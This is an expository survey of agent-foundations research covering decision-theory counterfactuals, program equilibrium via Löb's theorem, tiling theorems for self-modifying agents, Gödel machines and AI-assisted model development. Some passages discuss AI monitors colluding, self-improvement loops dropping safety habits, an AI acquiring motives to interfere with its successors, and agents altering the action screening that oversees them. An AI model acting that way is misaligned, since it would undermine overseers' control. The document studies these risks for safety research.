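Yudkowsky and Soares called the difficulty technical, not philosophical. In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor (posting as jessicata, 2026) argues that it is also philosophical and has no solution. She starts from a mathematical theory, such as Peano arithmetic, that can prove what any program returns, if it returns anything. A *computational logical counterfactual* supposes that a program behaves in a way it does not, for instance that it returns 10 when it really returns 5. Taylor argues that FDT needs such counterfactuals,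 that none exist, and that FDT is therefore ill-defined and cannot be adequately formalised.

Some of Schwarz's objections support her. When mathematicians suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions, and then reject the supposition. An agent that reasoned this way about its own output could prove both that taking both boxes would leave the opaque box empty and that it would leave it full. If the agent blocks some of these inferences, it needs a rule for which ones. Suppose a program in fact returns $B$ on one problem and $B'$ on another. If the agent imagines that the program returned $A$ on the first problem, should it still assume $B'$ on the second? The answer can change what the agent does, and FDT does not provide it.

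Yudkowsky and Soares defend reasoning about impossible alternatives by pointing out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although its being false may well be impossible. Mathematicians can do this because they don't know whether the conjecture is false. The comparison is therefore weaker than it seems, because an agent that has worked out its own choice has to reason about an alternative it knows to be impossible.

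Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* shows that most people can avoid the problem. If "my decision procedure" means whichever procedure I happen to have, then it could have given a different answer, because I could have had a different procedure. Schwarz had wondered why FDT was not set up this way. This reading is enough for Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion problem, but it fails for an agent that is certain which procedure it uses and stays certain while imagining other outputs. Humans are rarely that certain, but an AI that can read its own source code may be, and FDT was designed for such an AI.

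For such agents, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's own words mean. The theorist's logic stays intact, so the agent's probabilities can still obey the usual laws, which answers another of Schwarz's worries. Kocurek admits that this isn't a complete theory, because a sentence can be reinterpreted in vastly many ways and something must select the reasonable ones. These difficulties show that FDT, as published, is a complete rule only for an agent whose designers have already supplied the counterfactuals. They don't establish Taylor's stronger claim that nothing could ever select the reasonable reinterpretations.

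### What a solution would have to do

Soares and Fallenstein ask for a procedure that takes a description of an environment, an agent inside it and some preferences, and always identifies the best action available to that agent. The procedure would have to derive the dependencies that FDT takes as given, recognize the same algorithm written in another programming language, and handle an opponent that matches the agent only 98% of the time. In the five-and-ten problem, it would have to value the \$10 bill at \$10 even for an agent that was going to take the \$5, since that agent is making the mistake the procedure should correct.

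Logical induction looks like a natural candidate because its probabilities also cover unproved claims about what programs will do, but its market can fail to correct mistakes about actions the agent doesn't take. To bet that taking the \$10 would yield \$10, a trader can buy a share of "the agent takes the \$10 and gets \$10" and pay for it by selling the right fraction of a share of "the agent takes the \$10". If the agent takes the \$5, both sentences are false and both shares are worthless, so a trader who was right about the \$10 makes no more than one who was wrong. The inductor can therefore keep an absurd estimate of an option as long as that estimate stops the agent from trying it. Random experiments would settle some of these bets, but they bring back the problem of the security guard.

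Combining logical induction with UDT raises a further question, which Demski and Garrabrant call *logical updatelessness*. A UDT agent chooses with earlier beliefs, but a logical inductor's beliefs change every day, so the question is which day's beliefs the agent should use. Prices from a late day may already reflect what the agent is going to do, while prices from an early day avoid this problem but may be nonsense.

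## Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other

Two agents in the twin prisoner's dilemma can cooperate because they are exact copies. Programs that aren't copies can also cooperate if they can read each other's source code. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues developed such programs at a MIRI workshop in April 2013 and described them in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). The proof that they cooperate uses Löb's theorem, the same result that stops a proof-based agent from trusting its successor. This is the clearest case of provable agent behaviour that agent foundations produced. The theorems prove what particular programs will do against particular opponents, and two of the researchers wrote software that checked the results.

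In this one-round game, each program gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before choosing, each program receives the other's source code. Against a fixed move, defecting always earns one more point. But the opponent's move can depend on the code it reads, so a player who submits a program that defects may lose the opponent's cooperation. Two programs form a *program equilibrium* if neither player could score higher by submitting a different one.

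CliqueBot, a very simple program, achieves a cooperative equilibrium. It cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise, so even one extra space ends the cooperation. Running the opponent's code to see what it does is more flexible, but if the opponent does the same, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. A program can avoid this by cooperating without simulating some of the time, say 5%, and otherwise copying the simulated move. The chain then ends after about 20 steps on average, but the program sometimes cooperates with a defector. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) discusses several programs that cooperate with themselves in equilibrium, including one of this type.

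### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and defects otherwise. If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

It is less obvious what two FairBots do. Each cooperates only on a proof about the other, and both mutual cooperation and mutual defection look consistent. Let $A$ mean that the first FairBot cooperates with the second and $B$ that the second cooperates with the first, and let $\Box$ mean "PA proves". PA can establish the first three of these lines from the two programs' code:

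1. $\Box A \to B$. If PA proves that the first cooperates, the second finds the proof and cooperates.
2. $\Box B \to A$, for the same reason.
3. $\Box(A \wedge B) \to (A \wedge B)$. A proof that both cooperate yields a proof of each half, and then lines 1 and 2 apply.
4. $A \wedge B$, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

So both FairBots cooperate. Line 3 has the form "if this is provable, it is true". A parent could not prove this about its child's conclusions in general, but here PA needs it for only one sentence, and the implication holds because the programs cooperate when they find the proof.

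Barasz and colleagues credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev. In *AI cooperation in practice*, Cousin it analysed a simpler related program, which looks for a proof that its own output is 1 and returns 1 if it finds one.

The argument from Löb's theorem leads to whichever move the programs make only on finding a proof, whether that is cooperation or defection. Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022), discuss FairBot's mirror image, which cooperates unless it proves that the opponent defects. Two of these programs defect against each other, by the same argument with the moves swapped, even though the program seems nicer than FairBot because it never takes advantage of anyone.

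Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that when FairBot plays its mirror image, FairBot defects and the mirror image cooperates. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector. Critch, Dennis and Russell had conjectured this result but saw a gap in the symmetry argument, because the swap did not apply inside the proof checker. Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap with a proof system in which swapping the two moves keeps every proof valid and the same length.

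They also corrected an error about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, you defect". Given a long enough search, this program defects against every opponent, including one that always cooperates, with which Critch, Dennis and Russell had said it would cooperate. Finding a proof would make the program defect, so "I cooperate" would be false and the whole conditional true. By Löb's theorem, the conditional is therefore provable, and its proof is spurious in the same way as the one in the five-and-ten problem.

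### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 2 points where it could have had 3. PrudentBot avoids this by requiring two proofs before it cooperates:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

PA+1 is Peano arithmetic (PA) with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PrudentBot needs this axiom to prove that a program like FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA can prove that DefectBot defects, but it cannot rule out also proving the opposite, since that would mean proving its own consistency. PA+1 can rule this out, so it can prove that FairBot defects. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it could not cooperate with itself.

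The table shows how many points the program on the left gets against each opponent.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| **DefectBot** | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| **PrudentBot** | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

FairBot can easily prove that CooperateBot cooperates, so it cooperates in return. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot because CooperateBot fails the second test. Neither FairBot nor PrudentBot can prove that DefectBot cooperates, so both defect against it.

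Some people may find it unfair that PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, which always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues respond by comparing CooperateBot to a cold virus. The virus could defect by mutating into a form that puts you in hospital, where it might cause an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. You are technically in a prisoner's dilemma with a CooperateBot, yet nobody would cooperate in return by going out and infecting their friends.

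PrudentBot wins in this small field, but no program does best against every opponent. Barasz and colleagues define TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot. In a field full of TrollBots, CooperateBot would outscore PrudentBot.

### Putting a limit on the search

FairBot as defined would search forever when no proof exists. A usable version, FairBot$_k$, checks every possible proof of up to $k$ symbols and defects if none works. It seems that two such programs should defect, because a proof that FairBot$_k$ will succeed would apparently have to follow its search through all those proofs, making it far too long for FairBot$_k$ to find.

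Critch showed otherwise in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). Let $\varphi[k]$ be a statement about the number $k$, let $\Box_k$ mean "has a proof of at most $k$ symbols", and let $S$ be the proof system. If

$$S \text{ proves } \ \Box_k\,\varphi[k] \to \varphi[k] \ \text{ for all } k \text{ above some } k_1,$$

then there is a number $k_2$ such that $\varphi[k]$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols for every $k$ above $k_2$. Take $\varphi[k]$ to be "FairBot$_k$ cooperates with FairBot$_k$". If that sentence has a short enough proof, FairBot$_k$ finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds. Two copies therefore cooperate once $k$ is large enough.

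The proof fits within the limit because it doesn't go through the search step by step. It applies an argument that holds for every limit $k$ to a particular $k$, and writing down a limit of a million takes only 20 binary digits. The proof therefore grows much more slowly than the limit. Nobody has calculated how high the limit must be for any particular proof system, and *Math for AI safety* lists this as an open problem.

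Duclaux and colleagues checked the bounded theory in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs. The proof is about 159,000 lines long, mostly written by AI agents, and took about two months. Critch had assumed that a system can verify its own proofs with only a proportional increase in length. The Lean proof replaces this assumption with a proven bound that is much larger but still sufficient.

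PrudentBot is harder to adapt to a limit on proof length. It must prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot, and if the opponent searches for proofs, PrudentBot must prove that the search fails. That proof may take more symbols than the limit allows. If PrudentBot uses the same limit $k$ for both of its tests, its behaviour depends on an open question about how long these proofs have to be. If they fit within the limit, PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and if they don't, it defects against both. Barasz and colleagues had expected all their theorems to hold with the right choice of limits, and a larger limit for the DefectBot test may still make that true.

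The time needed to search for a proof is a worse problem. With an alphabet of 20 symbols there are more than $10^{130}$ strings of 100 symbols, and each extra symbol multiplies the number of strings by 20. Useful proofs are much longer than 100 symbols. Because running their programs is impractical, Duclaux and colleagues prove what the programs do.

### Building the proof instead of searching for it

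In *Direct construction of proofs in polynomial time*, cousin_it (December 2026) proposed that programs write the proof they need instead of searching for it. The time required would then grow only as a fixed power of the size of the problem.

For two identical programs, the task reduces to writing one program, called Program, that returns a proof of

$$P = \text{“Program returns a valid proof of } P\text{”}.$$

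The difficulty is that the proof has to justify all the steps that went into writing it. If each step took even two lines to justify, writing those lines would take more steps, which would need more lines, and the proof would never catch up. cousin_it divides the work between two subprograms:

1. *Helper* returns a proof of $H$, a sentence meaning that if Helper succeeds in proving $H$, Program succeeds in proving $P$.
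2. *VerifyHelper* returns a proof of $VH$, the sentence "Helper returns a valid proof of $H$".
3. *Program* calls both and joins their proofs. $H$ states that $P$ follows from $VH$, so the two together prove $P$.

VerifyHelper runs Helper in an emulator, records every step, and runs a proof checker on the result. It turns this record into a long, routine proof of $VH$. Helper has to show that the rest of the process works if Helper does. It does this by filling in a template that contains ready-made proofs that the emulator and the checker work correctly on every input. These imply that VerifyHelper will succeed if Helper does, and that joining Helper's proof to VerifyHelper's will give a proof of $P$.

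The finished proof can cover its own construction because it lists only Helper's steps one by one. Suppose Helper takes 1,000 steps and VerifyHelper needs 10,000 lines to record them. Writing those lines takes many more steps, which the proof doesn't list because the general proof about the emulator already covers them. That general proof is the same length however long the emulator runs. Helper also doesn't need to assume that it will succeed, since $H$ only states what follows if it does.

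cousin_it thinks the method can also prove that Program finishes within a given polynomial time limit, so two agents that both know they are short of time could use it. But nobody has implemented it. cousin_it admits to having been too lazy to code it up, and credits the key idea to the free version of Sonnet, an Anthropic language model.

The method loses part of FairBot's advantage over CliqueBot, because a template can fail after a small change to an opponent's code that leaves its behaviour the same, whereas an exhaustive search can find a proof however the code is written. cousin_it suggests that agents could publish partial proofs about themselves for others to build on. They would first negotiate a joint plan by other means, then use the proof only as a "handshake" to confirm that everyone will follow it. Separating the two steps seems reasonable, but the proposal includes no theory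 of the negotiation, which cousin_it calls "a bit fuzzy".

### What the players must know about each other

All these results assume that each program receives the other's real code. Barasz and colleagues call this perfectly reliable exchange one of the most artificial parts of the setup. They show that two FairBots can cooperate even if their proof systems contradict each other, as long as both can prove everything in some common system strong enough for the Löb argument. They present their theorems as showing only that such cooperation is possible.

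Programmers in open tournaments have mostly not used proofs. In the AXRP podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), host Daniel Filan recalled that many entrants in one tournament looked for a string of text that meant "I will cooperate with you". In a 2013 tournament, the top three programs ignored their opponents' code and played randomly, according to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026).

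Duclaux and colleagues used a simulation with eight programs to test how much the programs need to know about each other. Each program received only probabilities about which opponent it faced, and cooperated if it was confident enough that the opponent was one it would normally cooperate with. They measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that this information removed. When programs required 80% confidence, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. Duclaux and colleagues warn that AI systems assigned to check each other could use this kind of cooperation to collude.

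Language models can now play such games without formal proofs, but they need some help to cooperate. The benchmark *CoopEval* (2026) found that current models nearly always defect in social dilemmas when no mechanism supports cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand a strategy from its code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84.2% when every name in the code was scrambled.

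Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that played each other and could read the opponent's code. They ran each pairing ten times, with ten stages per run. Between stages, the agents could rewrite their programs after seeing the opponent's previous version. The programs examined their opponents' code much less after the first stage. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents settled on simple strategies that respond to the opponent's past moves. This is weak evidence about program equilibrium, because repetition can sustain cooperation without anyone reading code. In a simulation of evolution based on the scores, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable.

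Glass used strategies written as plain English documents instead of code. In his game, one player sees the other's strategy, then decides whether to share a sum equally or take it all. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, read both players' documents and made the decision. Glass paired each of nine strategies with every strategy, including itself, which gave 81 decisions. Mirror, which shares with any strategy that would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. Always sharing came eighth with 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other models agreed with 79 and 78 of the decisions.

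Mirror is close to a plain-English version of FairBot, but no theorem determines what happens when it meets itself. Its document is consistent with both sharing and taking. Claude, as the judge, chose sharing, but another judge could choose taking without misreading the document.

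## When an expected-utility agent has no reason to rewrite itself

Löb's theorem helps two programs cooperate, but it still prevents an agent that acts only on proof from approving a successor as capable as itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues dropped the requirement of proof. Their agents maximize expected utility and trust a successor if they would not want to change it.

The definition of tiling divides an agent into *agent-moments*, each of which is the agent at the time of one decision. One agent-moment trusts another if, given the opportunity, it does not prefer to modify the other. A set of properties tiles if earlier agent-moments trust later ones, relative to a range of modifications that could remove those properties. The range matters because, by this definition, an agent-moment that cannot modify anything trusts every other.

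The definition can also be used to test decision theories. A CDT agent that will face Newcomb's problem tomorrow, and that the predictor has not yet examined, can expect about \$11,000 if it stays as it is and about \$990,000 if it rewrites itself into an agent that takes only the opaque box. Because the rewrite would cause the better prediction, CDT recommends its own replacement. UDT agents already act as they would have wanted to commit to acting, so they should have less reason to restrict their future choices. Demski and colleagues knew of no published tiling theorem for UDT, and they presented theirs as "mathematical sketches".

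### What a rewrite does to a policy

A policy lists one action for every observation the agent could make, including its memories. Some actions are self-modifying. Each such action $a$ has a list, $\mathrm{mod}(a)$, of the policy entries it overwrites, and a counterpart, $\hat a$, which looks the same from outside but overwrites nothing. For example, if $a$ is a robot soldering its own circuits, $\hat a$ is the robot pretending to solder them.

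To see how the agent will really behave, take a self-modifying action $a$ that the policy $\pi$ lists for observation $o$, and replace $\pi$ with

$$\mathrm{elim}(\pi, o, a)(o') = \begin{cases} \hat a & \text{if } o' = o \\ a' & \text{if } (o', a') \text{ is in } \mathrm{mod}(a) \\ \pi(o') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Repeating this until no self-modifying actions remain gives the *effective policy*, $\mathrm{eff}(\pi)$.

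Suppose a household robot makes one choice in the morning and one in the evening. In the morning it can wait, solder its circuits so that it will recharge in the evening, or pretend to solder. In the evening it can clean or recharge. Recharging is worth 10 and cleaning is worth 4. Soldering and pretending to solder each waste time worth 1.

| Policy (morning, evening) | Effective policy | Utility |
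|---|---|---|
| wait, recharge | wait, recharge | 10 |
| wait, clean | wait, clean | 4 |
| pretend, recharge | pretend, recharge | 9 |
| pretend, clean | pretend, clean | 3 |
| solder, recharge | pretend, recharge | 9 |
| solder, clean | pretend, recharge | 9 |

The last policy lists cleaning for the evening, but the robot will recharge, because the morning's soldering overwrote that entry.

Demski and colleagues assume that the replacements always end in one definite result, which excludes rewrites that replace one another in an endless loop and rewrites that might fail. Their rewrites are also crude, because each one sets particular actions and none can inspect the current policy and adjust it accordingly.

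### Choosing the whole policy at once

UDT 1.1 agents pick the policy with the highest expected utility. The theorem about them needs one assumption, *policy fairness*, which is that two policies with the same effective policy have the same expected utility. In a fair world, an agent's expected utility can depend on what it does, such as walking east, but not on whether it is written in C++ or Python. The robot's world is fair, but it would stop being fair if a neighbour with an X-ray machine gave a prize worth 5 to robots that had really soldered themselves. Soldering would then be worth 14 and pretending still 9.

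Any policy that includes a rewrite has an effective policy that includes none, and by fairness the two have the same expected utility. A UDT 1.1 agent therefore never strictly prefers a policy in which it rewrites itself.

Demski and colleagues call this result "not very satisfying". The agent settles every action in advance with one calculation, so it never has to trust its own reasoning at another time. A powerful agent could not work like that, because it has to do some new thinking when it meets a new situation. The Vingean principle holds that an agent must trust a smarter successor without predicting its actions. The theorem avoids this requirement by assuming that the agent has already predicted all of those actions.

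The theorem also allows ties, because it rules out only a strict preference for rewriting. If soldering didn't lower the robot's expected utility, soldering and waiting would both be worth 10, and the robot would have no reason to choose one over the other.

### Choosing one action at a time

UDT 1.0 agents choose a separate action for each observation, without knowing what they will do elsewhere, which is closer to how a real agent would have to work. But they can fail to coordinate with themselves, and this gives them a reason to rewrite themselves. In the red and green button problem, an agent that gives itself only a 20% chance of pressing green on the other occasion values green at \$2 and red at \$4. If the agent also has a third option on the first occasion, to press green and rewire itself to press green again, it takes that option because it is worth the full \$10.

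The simplest way to get a theorem is to assume that such cases don't occur. *Policy coordination* is the assumption that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's actual one, the agent judges each of that policy's actions, taken separately, to be at least as good as the action it actually takes. The button problem violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but the agent judges each green press to be worse.

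Policy fairness and policy coordination together imply that a UDT 1.0 agent never strictly prefers a rewrite to every other action. Suppose it did at some observation. By policy fairness, its effective policy is as good as its actual policy. By policy coordination, the action in the effective policy is then at least as good as the rewrite. But that action is not a rewrite, which contradicts the supposition.

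The conclusion follows almost directly from the coordination assumption. Demski and colleagues write that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. The argument does not depend on how the agent makes those decisions.

### Knowing the rule but not the choice

Their main theorem tries to put the agent's own reasoning back in. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, but it need not know which action UDT 1.0 will select. The theorem has five assumptions:

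- *Limited self-modification*: a rewrite fixes exactly one action, at some other observation, and the action it fixes is not itself a rewrite.
- *Fine-grained fairness*: a rewrite is worth the same as pretending to rewrite while being about to take the fixed action anyway.
- *Knowledge of the decision procedure*: the agent is certain that each of its actions will be whichever one UDT 1.0 selects.
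- *Action coordination*: the agent is certain that this choice will match the later half of the best pair of actions, where a pair is one action now (not a rewrite) and one later.
- *Faith in joint argmax*: the agent values "I will later take my half of the best pair" at least as highly as it values the best pair itself.

Write $V(\ldots)$ for the expected utility that the agent's prior gives to a description of its own behaviour. Let $m$ be a rewrite that fixes the later action $f$, and let $a$ range over the present actions that are not rewrites. Then

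$$\begin{aligned} V(m) &= V(\hat m \text{ now},\ f \text{ later}) \\ &\le \max_a V(a \text{ now},\ f \text{ later}) \\ &\le \max_{a,\,b} V(a \text{ now},\ b \text{ later}) \\ &\le \max_a V(a \text{ now},\ \text{my half of the best pair later}) \\ &= \max_a V(a \text{ now},\ \text{whatever UDT 1.0 selects later}) \\ &= \max_a V(a \text{ now}). \end{aligned}$$

The first equality follows from fairness. The next two steps let the agent choose from more actions, which cannot lower the best available value. Faith in joint argmax then lets us replace a named later action with a description of it, and coordination lets us replace that description with the agent's own rule. The agent already knows that it follows this rule, so the last line can omit it. The robot values soldering at 9 and waiting at 10 because it knows that it will choose sensibly in the evening.

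This improves on the other two theorems because the agent reaches its conclusion by thinking about how it will decide. But Demski and colleagues see a weakness in the step that uses faith in joint argmax. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. Suppose a player would give itself a 70% chance of winning if it learned that it was about to make a certain knight move, and less for any other move, but it hasn't yet worked out that the knight move is the one it rates highest. The assumption requires it to value "I will play whichever move I rate highest" at 70% already. If it estimates 60% instead, a rewrite that forces the knight move looks ten percentage points better than leaving the choice to its later self, so the player has a reason to rewrite itself.

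They call the assumption almost a violation of the Vingean principle. The agent does not need to foresee its choice, but its estimate of how good the choice will be must be either as accurate as if it had foreseen the choice or too high. An agent that overestimates its future decisions therefore satisfies the assumption easily, so the theorem does not distinguish justified trust from overconfidence.

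The limit on rewrites is also severe. Demski and colleagues expect that researchers can loosen it considerably, though some limit will probably remain for agents that learn. A permanent change to an agent affects infinitely many later decisions, so the agent never sees all the results.

### What a bounded reasoner would still need

In the proof, the agent forms expectations about its own expectations. Christiano and his colleagues describe self-referring probabilities that would make this consistent, but no program can compute them. Demski and colleagues therefore turn to logical induction, which has its own difficulties.

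UDT agents rely on a prior, and a logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything. An agent that stuck to commitments based on them would be following nonsense. A variant of the counterfactual mugging suggests how it might do better. Omega's coin now has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega shows the agent some practice tosses before the one that counts. Say that ten practice tosses all land heads, so that the agent's probability for another head is 11/12. Omega might decide whether to pay on tails by asking what the agent would have done after seeing those same ten heads. Being willing to hand over the \$10 is then worth

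$$\tfrac{11}{12}(-10) + \tfrac{1}{12}(100) \approx -0.83$$

dollars, and a UDT agent refuses. (It pays whenever its probability for heads is below 10/11.) Alternatively, Omega might average over everything the practice tosses could have shown. In that case a UDT agent pays despite the ten heads, because its willingness to do so raises its chance of the \$100 whatever the practice tosses show.

The agent uses the practice tosses exactly when Omega does. Similarly, Demski and colleagues want a bounded agent to use the results of its own thinking unless it has a good reason to act on earlier beliefs. Nobody has found conditions that guarantee this, partly because it is unclear what an "observation" is for an agent that learns by thinking.

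One candidate is the agent's complete list of beliefs. The agent needs a probability for each possible list, but a logical inductor doesn't provide one. It prices only finitely many sentences each day, and a sentence that states all those prices is far longer than any sentence it prices. Sam Eisenstat's unpublished Bayesian logical induction adds rules for these longer sentences. If the agent learns tomorrow's price list, its probabilities must move to the prices on that list, and today's price for a sentence must equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, weighted by their probabilities. For example, a sentence that is priced at 50 cents today might be priced at 30 or 70 cents tomorrow, with equal chances. But the rules also allow the agent to be certain that tomorrow's price will be 50 cents again, and a reasoner that is still learning shouldn't be certain of that.

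Demski and colleagues conjecture that further conditions would be enough for a tiling theorem. These conditions include that expected values add up properly, and that an agent that believes a general statement also believes its instances, even instances too long to have a price. They haven't proved this, and they expect any resulting theorem to remain "woefully unrealistic".

### Other work on when self-modification is safe

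In all three theorems, the agent compares futures using only its current utility function. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes a 2016 result by Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter that self-modification is harmless exactly when an agent judges futures this way. It is dangerous for a "hedonistic" agent, which would adopt a goal that is easier to satisfy. An "ignorant" agent, which overlooks the effects of changing itself, is at risk because it is indifferent to such changes, like the robot that solders for free.

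More recent work has mostly concerned what an agent can check about a proposed change. By Rice's theorem, no program can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) extends this kind of limit to the relation between an agent and a proposed modification of it, using programs whose behaviour depends on their own descriptions. Better measures of success cannot overcome this limit, but restricting the agent to a finite set of proposals and a bounded evaluation can. The restriction ensures that the checks finish but makes the method less general.

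*A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) constructs two cases with the same language model, starting agent, tests, selection rules, and first successor. In one case the successor can go on to improve, while in the other no later change ever affects its expected reward on any task. Measurements of the first update therefore guarantee nothing about later ones unless something restricts what updates can do. The result concerns only the loss of the ability to improve and does not address safety, but it should discourage anyone who hopes to test one generation and trust the rest.

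An agent that rewrites itself to gain utility can also damage its ability to learn. Wang and colleagues identified this conflict, and *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) discusses it. If an agent can expand its set of possible hypotheses without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer teach it anything general. The agent might then become hard to correct even if its goals stay the same.

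### Gödel machines with and without proofs

People who build self-improving systems have mostly replaced guarantees with tests. The older ideal is the Gödel machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It would rewrite its own code only after finding a proof that the rewrite increased its expected utility. It would presumably face the Löbian obstacle whenever the rewritten version would approve further rewrites in the same way.

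A more immediate difficulty, which *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) points out, is that most changes to an AI system can't in practice be proved beneficial. Even a tool for running tests, which seems obviously useful to a coding agent, might confuse the agent, depending on how its underlying model was trained.

Their own system does not require proofs. It starts with a single coding agent, made up of a fixed language model and the code that directs it. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent reads the logs of its own failures on a benchmark, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The system then tests the new version on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores no higher than its parent.

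After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original. On Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and generating several solutions before picking one. They also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model not used in the run. With that model, the original code scored 19% and the evolved code 59.5%. Two control experiments did worse. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, and progress soon tapered off. In the other, the system kept only its latest version, so a bad change hindered all later versions. The best agent's ancestors include two that scored below their own parents, which is a good reason to keep weaker versions.

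No agent in this system decides whether to trust its successor. A fixed rule selects parents from an archive, and Zhang and colleagues did not let the agents change either one. They ran everything in isolated environments with time limits, and found no harmful behaviour. They also warned that the loop could make misalignment worse over the generations if a benchmark leaves out properties that people care about, such as safety. For instance, if a cautious habit makes an agent fail a few benchmark tasks, versions without the habit score higher and have more descendants.

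Perrier (2026) observes in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that the Gödel machine and the Darwin Gödel Machine both depend on something their updates do not change. For the first, it is the background against which it proves that a change is beneficial, and for the second, it is the benchmark. Hyperagents and the Gödel Agent have less of this protection because, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), they can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

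### When Claude helps to build the next Claude

AI companies now run a version of this process on a much larger scale. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year. Soni (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work and did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic introduced the measure in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee its agents and where its computing power goes.

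METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Readers cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative (METR, 2026, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*).

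The tiling theorems apply to this process only loosely. Their agents have a fixed set of observations and actions and can already find the action that is best by their own utility function, so a rewrite can change what an agent does but cannot make it better at thinking. A company trains a new model because it hopes the model will think better. Training may also give the new model different goals, while the theorems assume a single utility function throughout. Nobody has shown that Claude maximizes expected utility, let alone that it follows UDT. Even if all the assumptions held, the theorems would establish only stability, since an agent with terrible goals can satisfy them too.

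The proofs are more useful as a guide to what might go wrong, because an agent could acquire a motive to interfere with its successors if any of the assumptions fails. For example, an AI doing research might expect the next model to choose worse experiments than one it can name today. Like the chess player at 60%, it should then, by its own judgement, choose the experiment now rather than leave the choice to its successor. An evaluator could look for that sort of judgement in a real system, although the theorems don't show how common it is.

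For now, Anthropic relies on an external check on its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and Anthropic screened every action before an agent carried it out. The screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or more than 20,000 in all. It resembles the fixed archive of the Darwin Gödel Machine, and it protects people only as long as the agents cannot alter it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, makes the general point that self-improvement can change the safeguards themselves. Once a revised system chooses its own successors, people need to recheck the guarantees they established for the previous version.

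## Modelling a world that contains the agent

The tiling theorems assume that an agent has a list of possible worlds and a probability for each. They do not specify which worlds belong on the list, or what it means for the agent to be in one of them. The best earlier answers came from Ray Solomonoff, who defined ideal prediction in 1964, and Marcus Hutter, who extended the definition to action in 2000. Both treated the agent as separate from the world it is learning about. Researchers in the program who work on world-models are trying to describe an agent that is part of that world.

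### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's predictor receives a sequence of bits, one at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next bit. Its hypotheses are all the programs for a universal computer, one that can run any program. A program $\ell$ bits long starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, the chance of writing it by tossing a coin for every bit. The predictor discards programs whose output disagrees with the bits it has seen, and takes a weighted average of the remaining programs' predictions.

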